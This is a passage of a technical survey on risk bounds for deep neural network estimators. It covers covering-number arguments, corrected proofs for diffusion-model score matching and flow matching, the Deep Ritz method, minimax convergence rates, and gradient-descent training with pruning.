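Kengne and Wade try to derive the variance condition from the boundedness of the excess loss, rather than listing it as an assumption. Their proof replaces the mean of $|q_f|$ with the mean of $q_f$, which is wrong because the excess loss can be negative. In the coin example, the mean of $|q_f|$ is 1 and the mean of $q_f$ is $2\gamma$.

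Because of this gap, their theorem can give too fast a rate for absolute loss, even with independent data. For a target with $r$ derivatives and $d$ inputs, the rate is $n^{-r/(r+d)}$ up to logarithms. When $r > d$, this is faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which contradicts the lower bound of Deng and colleagues. The argument works if we assume the variance condition, which logistic loss satisfies when the scores and log-odds are bounded.

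One application is a series in which each value is a function of a few earlier values, and perhaps of another series, plus fresh noise. The series is α-mixing at an exponential rate if the function's maximal slopes in the earlier values add up to less than 1, a similar condition holds for the other series, and the noise has a positive, uniformly continuous density and finite variance. The excess risk in these theorems is the error on an independent draw from the same distribution, not the error in predicting the next value of the training series.

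### Why the cover does not change

Dependence between observations changes the tail bound for each centre of the cover but does not change the covering number. A sup-norm cover is accurate on any sample, including one that is dependent or chosen by an adversary, and the union bound does not require independence. The proof therefore uses assumptions about the data only to bound the deviation for one fixed function at a time.

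Bounds that use a cover built on the sample points are harder to extend to dependent observations. Their proof swaps an observation $X_i$ with an independent copy $X_i'$, called a ghost, and relies on the joint distribution staying the same. In a time series, $X_i$ depends on its neighbours and $X_i'$ does not, so a single swap changes the joint distribution.

Deng and colleagues list other settings in which the sup-norm cover works without change, including adversarial training, where the loss at an input is the worst loss over all inputs within some distance of it. Two networks that agree at the sample points can differ elsewhere, so a cover on the sample doesn't control this loss. But if two networks are within $\delta$ everywhere, their worst-case losses differ by at most $\Lambda\delta$, so the slow-rate bound also holds here with the same covering number.

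The cover also remains valid under *covariate shift*, when new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, but the risk bound changes. If the density of the new inputs is at most $w$ times that of the training inputs, and the regression function $f_0$ is the same, the expected squared distance to $f_0$ is at most $w$ times as large. For training inputs spread evenly over the unit square and new inputs spread evenly over one quarter of it, $w = 4$, and a bound of 0.0025 becomes 0.01. If new inputs fall where the training density is zero, $w$ is infinite, because the cover is still accurate there but the sample gives no information about which members of the cover are close to $f_0$.

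## Diffusion models, flow matching and differential equations

A diffusion model generates new data, such as images, by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps, each guided by a neural network. The training data has no labelled responses, so the training procedure creates them from noise that it adds to the data, which makes training a regression with squared loss. The covering argument therefore applies with few changes.

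### Denoising score matching

Let $X$ be a data point with $d$ coordinates in $[-1,1]$, and let $Z$ be a vector of $d$ independent standard normal variables. The noisy version of $X$ at time $t$ is

$$X_t = e^{-t}X + \sigma_t Z, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 1 - e^{-2t}.$$

The noise is slight at small $t$, and almost nothing of $X$ remains at $t = 5$. The gradient of $\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the density of $X_t$, is called the *score*. It points from a noisy value towards more likely ones. Running the noising process backwards, which turns noise into data, requires knowing only the score.

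Nobody knows the score, but it is an average of quantities that are easy to compute. Given $X$, the noisy value is normal, and the gradient of its log density at $X_t$ is $-Z/\sigma_t$. Averaging over all the data points that could have produced the noisy value $x$ gives

$$f_0(x,t) = \nabla \log p_t(x) = \mathbb E\big[-Z/\sigma_t \,\big|\, X_t = x\big].$$

So the score is the regression function for the input $(X_t, t)$ and the response $-Z/\sigma_t$. *Denoising score matching* fits a network $f$ to these responses. The loss of one data point $x$ is an average over the noise, accumulated over the times from a small $t_0$ to a large $T$:

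$$\ell_f(x) = \int_{t_0}^{T} \mathbb E_Z \big\| f(e^{-t}x + \sigma_t Z,\, t) + Z/\sigma_t \big\|^2 dt .$$

As in ordinary regression, the excess risk is a squared distance, because the response has conditional mean $f_0$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb E[\ell_f(X)] - \mathbb E[\ell_{f_0}(X)] = \int_{t_0}^{T} \mathbb E\,\| f(X_t,t) - f_0(X_t,t)\|^2 dt .$$

Vincent proved this identity in 2011. Unlike the regression proof, this one has no separate noise term to bound, because $\ell_f$ already averages over $Z$, so its value at a data point involves no random noise.

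The difficulty is that the responses $-Z/\sigma_t$ are large at low noise levels. Each coordinate has variance $1/\sigma_t^2$, which is about 50 at $t = 0.01$ and 5,000 at $t = 0.0001$, so training uses only times $t \ge t_0$ for some $t_0 > 0$. The integral of $1/\sigma_t^2$ over time grows much more slowly as $t_0$ decreases. With $T = 5$, it is 7.0 for $t_0 = 0.01$ and 9.3 for $t_0 = 0.0001$, since halving $t_0$ adds only about 0.35.

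### A covering bound for the score

Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, adapted Schmidt-Hieber's proof to this loss. Suppose that $\ell_f(x) \le C_\ell$ for every network in the class and every data point, and let $\mathcal N$ be the covering number of the set of loss functions $\ell_f$ in the sup-norm. Their Theorem C.4 states that an exact empirical minimiser satisfies

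$$\mathbb E R(\hat f) \;\le\; 2 \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f) + \frac{2C_\ell}{n}\Big(\frac{37}{9}\log \mathcal N + 32\Big) + 3\delta .$$

The networks at time $t$ are limited to outputs of order $\sqrt{\log n}/\sigma_t$, so $C_\ell$ is of order $\log^2 n$ when $t_0$ is a power of $1/n$ and $T$ is of order $\log n$.

A cover of the networks also gives a cover of the losses. For a fixed data point $x$, the loss $\ell_f(x)$ is the squared length of the error $f(X_t,t) + Z/\sigma_t$, viewed as a vector with an entry for every time and every value of the noise. If two networks differ by at most $\eta$ everywhere, their error vectors differ in length by at most $\eta\sqrt{T - t_0}$, and their losses by at most $2\eta\sqrt{C_\ell (T-t_0)}$. A grid on the weights controls a network only on a bounded region, but noisy inputs can be arbitrarily large. Oko and colleagues therefore cover the networks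 on a box with sides of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, since inputs rarely fall outside it. The metric entropy is still of the order of the number of non-zero parameters times the depth times a logarithm.

### The error in the proof

Like Schmidt-Hieber's proof, the proof of Theorem C.4 applies Bernstein's inequality to normalised sums, which requires a variance condition. Let $q_f = \ell_f - \ell_{f_0}$ be the excess loss. From $|q_f| \le C_\ell$, the proof concludes that

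$$\mathbb E\big[q_f(X)^2\big] \;\le\; C_\ell\, \mathbb E\big[q_f(X)\big].$$

This would follow if $q_f$ were never negative, as with the squared distances in regression. But the true score is only the best predictor on average over data points, and another network can do better on some of them. Kengne and Wade made the same mistake in their argument in the previous section.

The inequality fails in a small example. Let the data be 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, consider only the time $t = 2$, and let $f = f_0 + 0.01$. The excess loss is about $-0.0026$ at the data point 1 and $+0.0028$ at $-1$, so its mean is 0.0001 and its second moment is 0.0000073. The largest loss is 0.0215, so the inequality would require a second moment of at most 0.0000021.

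Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, report an error in the theorem's proof and give a new one with a different variance bound. They work on a time window $[t_k, 2t_k]$ and expand the difference of the two squared errors inside the time integral. This leaves fourth powers of the network's error, which they reduce to squares by showing that the error at time $t$ is rarely larger than order $(\log n)^{3/2}/\sigma_t$. The result is an *approximate* variance condition,

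$$\operatorname{Var} g_j \;\le\; C\Big(\frac{1}{n^2} + (\log n)^4\, R(f_j)\Big),$$

where $g_j$ is the difference between the excess losses at a ghost point and a real one. The $1/n^2$ pays for the rare noise draws on which the error is larger. It adds only about $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N}/n^{3/2}$ to the final bound, less than the main term $\log\mathcal N/n$. Their version of the theorem is

$$\mathbb E R(\hat f) \;\le\; 3 \inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f) + \frac{C(\log n)^6}{n}\max(1, \log\mathcal N) + 12\delta .$$

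The repair thus replaces the factor 2 with 3 and $C_\ell$ with $(\log n)^6$. The 3 is avoidable. It appears because the proof also bounds the sampling error of the best network in the class, which is zero in expectation since that network does not depend on the data.

The logarithms are avoidable too, if we apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the whole error vector instead of separately at each time. Let $a$ and $b$ be the error vectors of $f$ and $f_0$ at a data point $x$. Then

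$$|q_f(x)| = \big|\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\big| \;\le\; \|a-b\|\,(\|a\|+\|b\|) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C_\ell}\,\|a-b\| ,$$

provided that $C_\ell$ also bounds the loss of the true score, which the original proof needs as well. The average of $\|a-b\|^2$ over data points is exactly $R(f)$, so

$$\mathbb E\big[q_f(X)^2\big] \;\le\; 4C_\ell\, R(f).$$

The step in the original proof was therefore wrong by a factor of at most 4. The two-point example comes close to this factor if the error 0.01 is made much smaller. With $\nu = 4C_\ell$ and centres from inside the class, the fast-rate bound of the previous section gives

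$$\mathbb E R(\hat f) \;\le\; 2 \inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f) + \frac{32}{3}\,C_\ell\,\frac{\log\mathcal N + 1}{n} + 3\delta .$$

The factor in front of $C_\ell\log\mathcal N/n$ is 10.7, about 30% larger than the 8.2 in the published theorem. The theorem is otherwise essentially right.

For one-dimensional data, we can use the running example's network, with the noisy value and the time as its two inputs. Its output, limited to $[-3,3]$, predicts $Z$, and we divide this prediction by $-\sigma_t$ to get the score. With $t_0 = 0.0001$ and $T = 5$, $C_\ell$ is about 137. A plain grid on the 150 parameters gives a metric entropy of about 3,000 at $\delta = 0.001$, if we ignore the rare noisy values outside $[-5,5]$. A network that always predicts zero has excess risk at most 9.3, and the bound falls below that at about 470,000 data points.

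### Low noise and unbounded data

Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2025), in *Generalization bounds for score-based generative models*, credit Yakovlev and Puchkin with pointing out the flaw in Theorem C.4, and prove another replacement. It allows data without a bound, as long as their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution and the score is sufficiently smooth. The loss is then unbounded, so the proof clips it at a level that costs only powers of $\log n$. For training on a time window $[t_a, t_b]$ with $t_a \ge 1/n$ and networks bounded by $V$, their Proposition 12 gives

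$$\mathbb E R(\hat f) \;\le\; 3\inf_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f) + \frac{c_n}{n}\,\log\max\{\mathcal N(1/n),\, n\} ,$$

where $\mathcal N(1/n)$ counts networks rather than losses. Apart from powers of $\log n$ and constants that depend on the noising process, $c_n$ is $(t_b - t_a)(1 + V^2 + 1/t_a)$.

This factor can be large when the noise is low. The true score at time $t_a$ can be of order $1/\sqrt{t_a}$, so $V^2$ must be about $1/t_a$, and $c_n$ is roughly the length of the window divided by its starting time. That ratio is 50,000 for a single window from 0.0001 to 5, but 1 for a window from $t_a$ to $2t_a$. Stéphanovitch and colleagues therefore cut the time axis into windows whose endpoints double (16 are enough to get from 0.0001 to 5), cut the later ones further, and train a separate network on each piece. The bound on the integrated loss in the previous subsection avoids this problem because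 it sums over the noise levels instead of applying the worst one to the whole window. But separate windows also allow smaller networks at later times, because the score gets smoother as the noise grows.

### Data points and noise draws

All of these bounds assume that the training algorithm can compute $\ell_f(X_i)$ exactly. In practice it can't, because $\ell_f$ is an integral over time and noise. The algorithm draws $M$ triples, each consisting of a random data point from the sample, a random time and fresh noise, and minimises the average squared error over them. So there are two sample sizes: the number of data points $n$, which is fixed, and $M$, which can be as large as computing time allows.

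The extra error enters the existing bound as an optimisation gap, because a network that minimises the average over the triples does not exactly minimise the average of $\ell_f(X_i)$. Given the $n$ data points, the triples are independent, so the covering argument can also bound this gap.

The number of triples $M$ needed depends on how the times are drawn. If $t$ is uniform on $[0.0001, 5]$, one draw near the lower end contributes about 25,000 to an estimate of the integral of $1/\sigma_t^2$, whose true value is 9.3. Oko and colleagues find that uniform times require $M$ of order $n/t_0$, or 10,000 triples per data point at $t_0 = 0.0001$. They also propose drawing $t$ with density proportional to $1/t$ and multiplying the loss by a weight proportional to $t$. The expected loss stays the same, but no draw in the example now contributes more than 54. With this change, they conclude that $M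 = n$ is enough up to logarithmic factors.

That conclusion relies on a gap of order $\log\mathcal N/M$, which is doubtful. The proof reuses the argument of Theorem C.4, but that theorem compares with the best function of all, while the proof compares with the best network in the class. When the class is not convex, comparing with its best member in general gives only the slow rate, as the two-constant example in the previous section showed. The gap is then of order $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/M}$, and reducing it to $\log\mathcal N/n$ takes $M = n^2/\log\mathcal N$ triples. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\log\mathcal N = 3{,}000$, this is about 33 triples per data point, constants aside. Training that passes over the data many times with fresh noise easily reaches that number.

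Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, analyse the exact minimiser and the Monte Carlo minimiser separately, and state how many draws make the second as good as the first. Their time axis consists of steps, with step length $h$ at time $t$. The number of draws they require for a step is a constant times

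$$\frac{\sigma_t^4}{h^2}$$

times a power of $n$ and logarithmic factors. Near zero their steps shorten in proportion to $t$, so this ratio varies only by a factor of about 5 over all noise levels, and low noise does not require many more draws. The power of $n$ is the expensive part. It grows with the number of coordinates of the data, because the theorem's network does too.

Chakraborty and colleagues need such a large network because it closely approximates the score of the noised *sample*. This score minimises the empirical loss over all functions, and a model with exactly this score would reproduce the training points. The data points then contribute to the error through the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from, which does not involve the covering number. Oko and colleagues instead keep the network class small enough that it cannot fit that score closely.

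### Flow matching

Flow matching also turns noise into data, but along straight lines. For a data point $X$ and noise $Z$, let $X_t = (1-t)Z + tX$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. The velocity along this line is $X - Z$, and the network learns to predict it from $X_t$ and $t$. We generate new data by following the predicted velocities from a random starting point, which amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation.

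The regression function is the expected velocity given $X_t$, so the excess risk is again a squared distance, and the inequality $\mathbb E[q_f^2] \le 4C_\ell R(f)$ holds by the same calculation. The responses no longer blow up, because for a data point $x$ the expected squared length of $x - Z$ is $\|x\|^2 + d$ at every time. So $C_\ell$ stays bounded without early stopping if the data and the networks are bounded.

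For data without a bound, an approximate variance condition takes over. Split the data points into those where both losses are at most $C$ and the rest. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[q_f(X)^2\big] \;\le\; 4C\,R(f) + \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the contribution of the rest. In Bernstein's inequality, $\tau$ adds a term of order $\sqrt{\tau\log\mathcal N/n}$, which is harmless once $\tau$ is below about $\log\mathcal N/n$. With normal tails, a level $C$ of order $\log n$ achieves this. Very large losses also have to be clipped, since the inequality needs bounded terms.

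Even if the error in the velocity is small, the generated data may have a distribution far from the right one, because the differential equation can magnify errors. They can grow by up to the exponential of the integral over time of the velocity's steepest slope. If this slope is $1/r$ when time $r$ remains, and the path is stopped at $r = 0.0001$, errors can grow by a factor of 10,000. With a slope of $1/\sqrt r$, the factor is only about 7. According to Stéphanovitch and colleagues, an analysis of flow matching by Fukumizu and colleagues (2024) has a flaw in its integration bounds that seems to affect the whole proof. They say that Kunkel and Trabs (2025) avoid the problem by using velocities whose steepest slope has a finite integral over time.

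### The Deep Ritz method

Some differential equations have solutions that minimise an energy. Weinan E and Bing Yu proposed the Deep Ritz method in 2018, which minimises such an energy over a class of networks. Take the equation $-\Delta u + u = g$ on the unit cube, where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $u$ in each coordinate, $g$ is a known function, and the slope of $u$ across the boundary is zero. Its solution $u^*$ minimises

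$$\mathcal E(u) = \int \Big(\tfrac12\|\nabla u(x)\|^2 + \tfrac12 u(x)^2 - g(x)u(x)\Big)dx .$$

The integral is an expectation over a uniformly distributed point $x$, so an average over $n$ random points estimates it. Because the computer simulates these points, their distribution is known exactly and $n$ is limited only by computing time. There are no responses and no noise.

The energy is quadratic in $u$, and its first-order change at $u^*$ is zero, so the excess energy is half a squared distance:

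$$\mathcal E(u) - \mathcal E(u^*) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla u - \nabla u^*\|^2 + (u-u^*)^2\big].$$

This distance includes the gradient, so the approximation error does too. A network that is close to $u^*$ everywhere but oscillates rapidly around it has large excess energy.

The excess loss at a single point can be negative here as well, but the variance condition holds. If $u$ and $u^*$ are bounded by $B_0$, $g$ is bounded by $G$, and the gradients of $u$ and $u^*$ have length at most $B_1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\nu = 2B_1^2 + 2(B_0+G)^2$. For example, with two inputs and $u^*(x) = \cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$, we have $g = (2\pi^2+1)u^*$, and $\nu$ is about 965. The excess energy of the function $u = 0$ is 2.6. With a metric entropy of 5,000, the fast-rate bound falls below this value at about 4 million points, and at 100 million points the bound is 0.10. A regression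 problem would need that many measurements, but here generating the points takes only computing time.

The cover now has to be accurate for the gradient as well as the function, which is impossible with a finite cover for ReLU networks. The slope of $\max(x - v, 0)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = v$. For two different values of $v$, however close, the slopes differ by 1 between the two jumps, so no finite list of slopes comes within 0.4 of the slope for every $v$ in the sup-norm.

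Squaring the ReLU removes the jump in its slope. The function $\max(x-v,0)^2$ has slope $2\max(x-v,0)$, and moving $v$ by 0.05 changes both the value and the slope by at most 0.1 on $[0,1]$. Ten functions therefore cover both the values and the slopes for all $v$ in $[0,1]$ at $\delta = 0.1$. In deeper networks, the gradient is, by the chain rule, a product with factors from every layer, and the perturbation argument bounds the change in each factor. But squaring in every layer makes the values grow quickly. In the running example, the largest possible output rises from 310 to 82,810, and every further layer roughly doubles the logarithm of this number. An activation function with bounded slope and curvature, such as the hyperbolic tangent, avoids this growth.

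Alternatively, one can keep the ReLU and measure the cover on the simulated points, where only finitely many on/off patterns are possible. That again requires a ghost sample.

If the equation prescribes the values of $u$ on the boundary, the method usually adds a penalty for deviating from them and estimates it from a second simulated sample of boundary points. The penalty shifts the minimiser slightly away from $u^*$, and sampling more points does not remove this shift.

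## Convergence rates, and networks trained by gradient descent

If the network class grows with the sample at the right speed, the approximation error and the stochastic error both go to zero, and the bound gives the order of convergence in $n$. The large constants that made the numerical bounds uninformative in the running example do not affect this order, so the bound is most informative about convergence rates.

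### Smooth targets

Suppose $f_0$ is *β-smooth*, which roughly means it has β bounded derivatives. For $\beta = 1$, its slope is bounded. Schmidt-Hieber approximates such a function by cutting the unit cube into about $N$ small cubes of side $N^{-1/d}$ and computing a Taylor polynomial on each. The error is of order $N^{-\beta/d}$, the side length to the power β.

To compute a polynomial, a ReLU network has to multiply. Since $xy = \frac12\big((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\big)$, it is enough that the network can square. Let $g$ be the function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 on $[0, \frac12]$ and falls back to 0 on $[\frac12, 1]$. Applying it $k$ times gives a sawtooth $g_k$ with $2^{k-1}$ teeth, and for $x$ in $[0,1]$

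$$\Big| x^2 - \Big(x - \sum_{k=1}^m 4^{-k} g_k(x)\Big)\Big| \;\le\; 4^{-(m+1)} .$$

With $m = 10$ the error is below $10^{-6}$. This construction, due to Yarotsky, explains why the depth in these theorems grows like $\log n$. It also explains why ReLU networks benefit from any amount of smoothness, whereas most methods that fit piecewise linear functions gain nothing from smoothness beyond $\beta = 2$.

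The resulting network has of the order of $N\log n$ non-zero parameters. Up to logarithms, its squared approximation error is $N^{-2\beta/d}$ and the stochastic error is $N/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$N = n^{d/(2\beta+d)}, \qquad \mathbb E R(\hat f) \approx n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

For $\beta = 1$ and $d = 10$ the exponent is $-1/6$, so halving the error takes $2^6 = 64$ times the data. In general the sample has to grow by a factor of $2^{1 + d/(2\beta)}$:

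| Inputs $d$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 | 4 |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 67 million | 2,048 |

No other method avoids this, because Stone proved in 1982 that $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ is the minimax rate for β-smooth functions. The reason can be seen by dividing the cube into cells of side $h$ and letting $f_0$ have a bump of height $h^\beta$ on some cells and none on the others. About $nh^d$ observations fall in each cell. With noise variance 1, they are enough to tell whether there is a bump only if $nh^d \cdot h^{2\beta}$ is well above 1. At $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ this product equals 1, so every estimator gets a fixed share of the cells wrong, and its squared error is of order $h^{2\beta}$. With a million observations, $\beta = 1$ and $d = 10$, there are 100,000 cells with 10 observations each, and the bumps have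 height 0.32.

The minimax rate also limits how well small networks can approximate functions. If networks with far fewer non-zero parameters approximated every β-smooth function equally well, the risk bound would give a rate faster than the minimax rate, which is impossible. Schmidt-Hieber uses this argument to show that approximating every such function to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}/(L\log(1/\varepsilon))$ non-zero parameters.

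### Targets built from simpler functions

The curse of dimensionality in the table is a worst case over all smooth functions. Schmidt-Hieber assumes more structure, namely that the target is a composition

$$f_0 = g_q \circ g_{q-1} \circ \dots \circ g_0 ,$$

where each component of $g_i$ is $\beta_i$-smooth and depends on at most $t_i$ variables. An additive model, $f_0(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, is an example with two steps. The inner step consists of functions of one variable, so $t_0 = 1$. The outer step adds $d$ numbers, which makes $t_1 = d$, but addition is infinitely smooth.

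Errors in the inner functions pass through the outer ones. If an outer function has smoothness 1 or more, an inner error of size $e$ stays of order $e$. If an outer function has smoothness 1/2, like a square root near zero, the error can grow to order $\sqrt e$. This leads to the *effective smoothness* of step $i$, and to the rate of the slowest step:

$$\beta_i^* = \beta_i \prod_{\ell=i+1}^{q} \min(\beta_\ell, 1), \qquad \phi_n = \max_{i} \; n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)} .$$

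Theorem 1 of Schmidt-Hieber states that an empirical minimiser has expected excess risk at most a constant times $\phi_n L\log^2 n$ under the following conditions:

1. The output limit $F$ is at least 1 and at least as large as the bound on the functions $g_i$ and their derivatives.
2. The number of hidden layers $L$ is at most of order $n\phi_n$ and at least
$$\sum_{i=0}^q \frac{\beta_i+t_i}{2\beta_i^*+t_i}\,\log_2\big(4\max(t_i,\beta_i)\big)\,\log_2 n .$$
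3. Every hidden layer has at least of order $n\phi_n$ units.
4. The number of non-zero parameters $s$ is of order $n\phi_n\log n$.

The fractions in the depth condition come from the correction by Schmidt-Hieber and Vu. The original proof used the same number of cubes and the same multiplication accuracy for every step of the composition, and the corrected proof chooses them for each step separately. If later functions cut the effective smoothness of a step to less than half of $\beta_i$, the fraction exceeds 1 and that step needs more depth than the original condition required. Otherwise it needs no more, and usually less. For an additive model with $d = 10$, $\beta_0 = 1$ and a million observations, the minimum depth falls from 166 layers to 103, if we follow Schmidt-Hieber in treating the sum as a function with smoothness 20.

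For this additive model, $\phi_n = n^{-2/3}$, whatever the number of inputs. Halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 64 times as much. The input dimension disappears from the exponent because the network approximates each component separately. A function of $t_i$ variables needs only enough cubes to fill a $t_i$-dimensional space, and the number of components does not grow with $n$. The statistician need not know the functions $g_i$, or even which variables they use. Upper bounds on the $t_i$ and $\beta_i$ are enough to choose the depth, but the right $s$ depends on $\phi_n$, and hence on the unknown smoothness.

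Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no estimator can beat $\phi_n$ by more than a constant factor. This lower bound assumes that the inputs have a density bounded above and below, and that no $t_i$ exceeds the number of variables available at any earlier step. The proof again uses the bumps, this time in the slowest step. The earlier steps pass their inputs through unchanged, and each later step raises its input to the power $\min(\beta_\ell,1)$.

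Some methods, such as wavelet series, cannot exploit such structure. Take $f_0(x) = h(x_1 + \dots + x_d)$, where $h$ has smoothness $\alpha \le 1$. Networks achieve the rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$ up to logarithmic factors. Wavelet series, which represent a function as a weighted sum of fixed localised building blocks, do no better than $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. If $h$ is rough everywhere, about $2^{jd}$ blocks of width $2^{-j}$ have coefficients of the same size. A wavelet method has to estimate each coefficient separately, although they all come from one function of one variable.

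The theorem requires very sparse networks. In the additive example with a million observations, $n\phi_n$ is 100. Ignoring constants, the network has 103 layers of 100 units, which makes about a million possible parameters. Only about 1,400 of them may be non-zero, and the estimator has to select which ones.

### Logarithms and prefactors

The logarithmic factors omitted from a convergence rate can be large. With $L$ of order $\log n$, the bound for a β-smooth target is a constant times $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^3 n$. For $\beta = 1$ and $d = 10$, $n^{-1/6}\log^3 n$ increases until $n$ is about 66 million, where it reaches 290, and it does not fall below 1 until $n$ is about $10^{34}$. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that the logarithms are an artefact of the proof.

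For Lipschitz targets ($\beta = 1$), Ou and Bölcskei remove a factor of $\log^6 n$ from the best earlier rate and so reach the minimax rate exactly. With a million observations, this factor is about 7 million.

We can see how the logarithms cancel for functions of one variable by combining two of their results from the section on covering numbers. Networks of width $W$ with $L$ layers approximate every function with slope at most 1 to within order $1/M$, where $M = W^2L^2\log W$. Their metric entropy at resolution $\delta = 1/n$ is of order $W^2L^2\log W + W^2L\log n$. If $M = n^{1/3}$, then $\log n$ is at most of order $L\log W$, and the metric entropy is also of order $M$. The approximation theorem and the entropy bound therefore contain the same logarithm, and the risk is of order

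$$\frac{1}{M^2} + \frac{M}{n} = 2\,n^{-2/3} .$$

Counting parameters and treating the remaining logarithms separately, as in the first calculation above, misses this.

The constants in front depend on $d$, and in the original construction they are enormous. Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem allows for

$$141\,(d+\beta+1)^{3+d}\,N\,(m+6)$$

non-zero parameters, where $2^{-m}$ is the accuracy of the multiplications. For $d = 10$ and $\beta = 1$ the factor in front of $N(m+6)$ is $1.5 \times 10^{16}$. The target itself does not require this. A function with slope at most 1 differs from its value at the centre of a small cube by at most $\frac12\sqrt d\,N^{-1/d}$, so even a function that is constant on each cube has a squared error of at most $\frac d4 N^{-2/d}$. The large constant comes from the way the network computes the polynomials.

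Jiao, Shen, Lin and Huang, in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2023), prove a risk bound whose prefactor grows only polynomially in $d$ for a given smoothness. They also show that the exponent of $n$ depends on a lower dimension if the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface. The polynomial prefactor makes the bound smaller at every $n$, but without such a surface, halving the error in the example still takes 64 times the data.

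### When training falls short of the minimum

The rates so far are for exact empirical minimisers, which nobody knows how to compute for large networks. Because the optimisation gap $\Delta_n$ appears in both bounds of the complete lemma, Schmidt-Hieber's Theorem 1 has two regimes. If $\Delta_n$ is at most a constant times $\phi_nL\log^2n$, the excess risk is of that order too. If $\Delta_n$ is larger, then for some constant $C'$

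$$\frac{1}{C'}\,\Delta_n \;\le\; \mathbb E R(\hat f) \;\le\; C'\,\Delta_n ,$$

and the gap alone determines the order of the error.

Suppose that training in the additive example always stops at an empirical risk 0.01 above the minimum. Going from a million observations to a billion lowers $\phi_n$ from 0.0001 to 0.000001, but once the gap dominates, the error stays around 0.01 unless training also improves. Within these sparse classes, a method is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors exactly when it nearly minimises the empirical risk.

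The gap itself is hard to bound because it depends on the global minimum of a function with many local minima. Schmidt-Hieber mentions a heuristic from the physics of disordered magnets, according to which the local minima all lie in a narrow band above the global one. If this were proved, the width of the band would bound $\Delta_n$ for every algorithm that ends in a local minimum.

Recent proofs do not require training to reach a global minimum. The decomposition of the excess risk in the first section holds for any fixed comparison function $f$ in the class, and its second bracket is $\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f)$. It is therefore enough to choose one good network $f$ and show that the trained network's empirical risk is not much higher. Jiao and colleagues call an argument *complete* if it bounds the approximation, statistical and optimisation errors together,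 and their complete analyses compare the trained network with an explicitly constructed one. They use a *parallel network*, whose output is a weighted sum of the outputs of many small networks of the same size. They train it by projected gradient descent, which moves the weights back into a prescribed set after each step. The set keeps the class small enough for a covering bound, and the large number of subnetworks makes it likely that some of them start close to useful ones. The same approach works for the Deep Ritz method.

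### Gradient descent with pruning

Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, extend this idea from parallel networks to a fully connected network that they prune at random before training. The activation function is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Every unit above the first hidden layer keeps its connections to only $r$ randomly chosen units in the layer below. The output weights start at zero, and the other weights start at random values in fixed ranges. For a target with smoothness $p$, the input weights start in $[-A_n, A_n]$, with $A_n$ of order $n^{1/(2p+d)}\log n$.

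The algorithm tries a step size of $1/n$ and halves it until the step from $w$ to $w'$ with step size $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(w') \;\le\; \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(w)\|^2 ,$$

or until the step size reaches a fixed minimum, below which the inequality holds with high probability anyway. Training ends when the step sizes add up to 1. That takes at least $n$ steps and at most a number polynomial in $n$.

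This rule limits how far the weights can move. Adding the inequality over all steps shows that the sum of $\lambda_t\|\nabla\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(w_t)\|^2$ is at most twice the initial empirical risk. Step $t$ has length $\lambda_t\|\nabla\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(w_t)\|$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\|w_T - w_0\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_t\lambda_t}\;\sqrt{2\,\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(w_0)} .$$

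The initial network outputs zero, so its empirical risk is the average of $Y_i^2$. For responses like those in the running example, this average is at most about 2, and the weight vector moves a distance of at most about 2, regardless of the number of weights.

The trained weights therefore stay close to the ranges from which they started, and this limits the covering number. A grid on the parameters would be useless here because there are far more parameters than observations. Instead, Kohler and colleagues use the smoothness of the logistic function. If the weights are bounded and each unit has at most $r$ inputs, all derivatives of the network are bounded. A polynomial then approximates it well on any cube whose side is of order $1/A_n$, up to logarithms. There are about $A_n^d$ such cubes, and a class of piecewise polynomials is easy to cover. The metric entropy on the sample is

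$$\log\mathcal N \;\lesssim\; (\log n)^{4dL+1}\,n^{d/(2p+d)} ,$$

with no dependence on the width as long as the width is polynomial in $n$. The range of the input weights has taken over the role of the number of parameters.

The comparison network used to bound the optimisation error differs from the initial network only in its output weights. The initial network has so many random units that it contains many near copies of every useful subnetwork. Spreading the output weight over all the copies makes each weight tiny, so the comparison network is very close to the initial one. The empirical risk is almost convex in that region, so gradient descent reaches an empirical risk about as low as the comparison network's.

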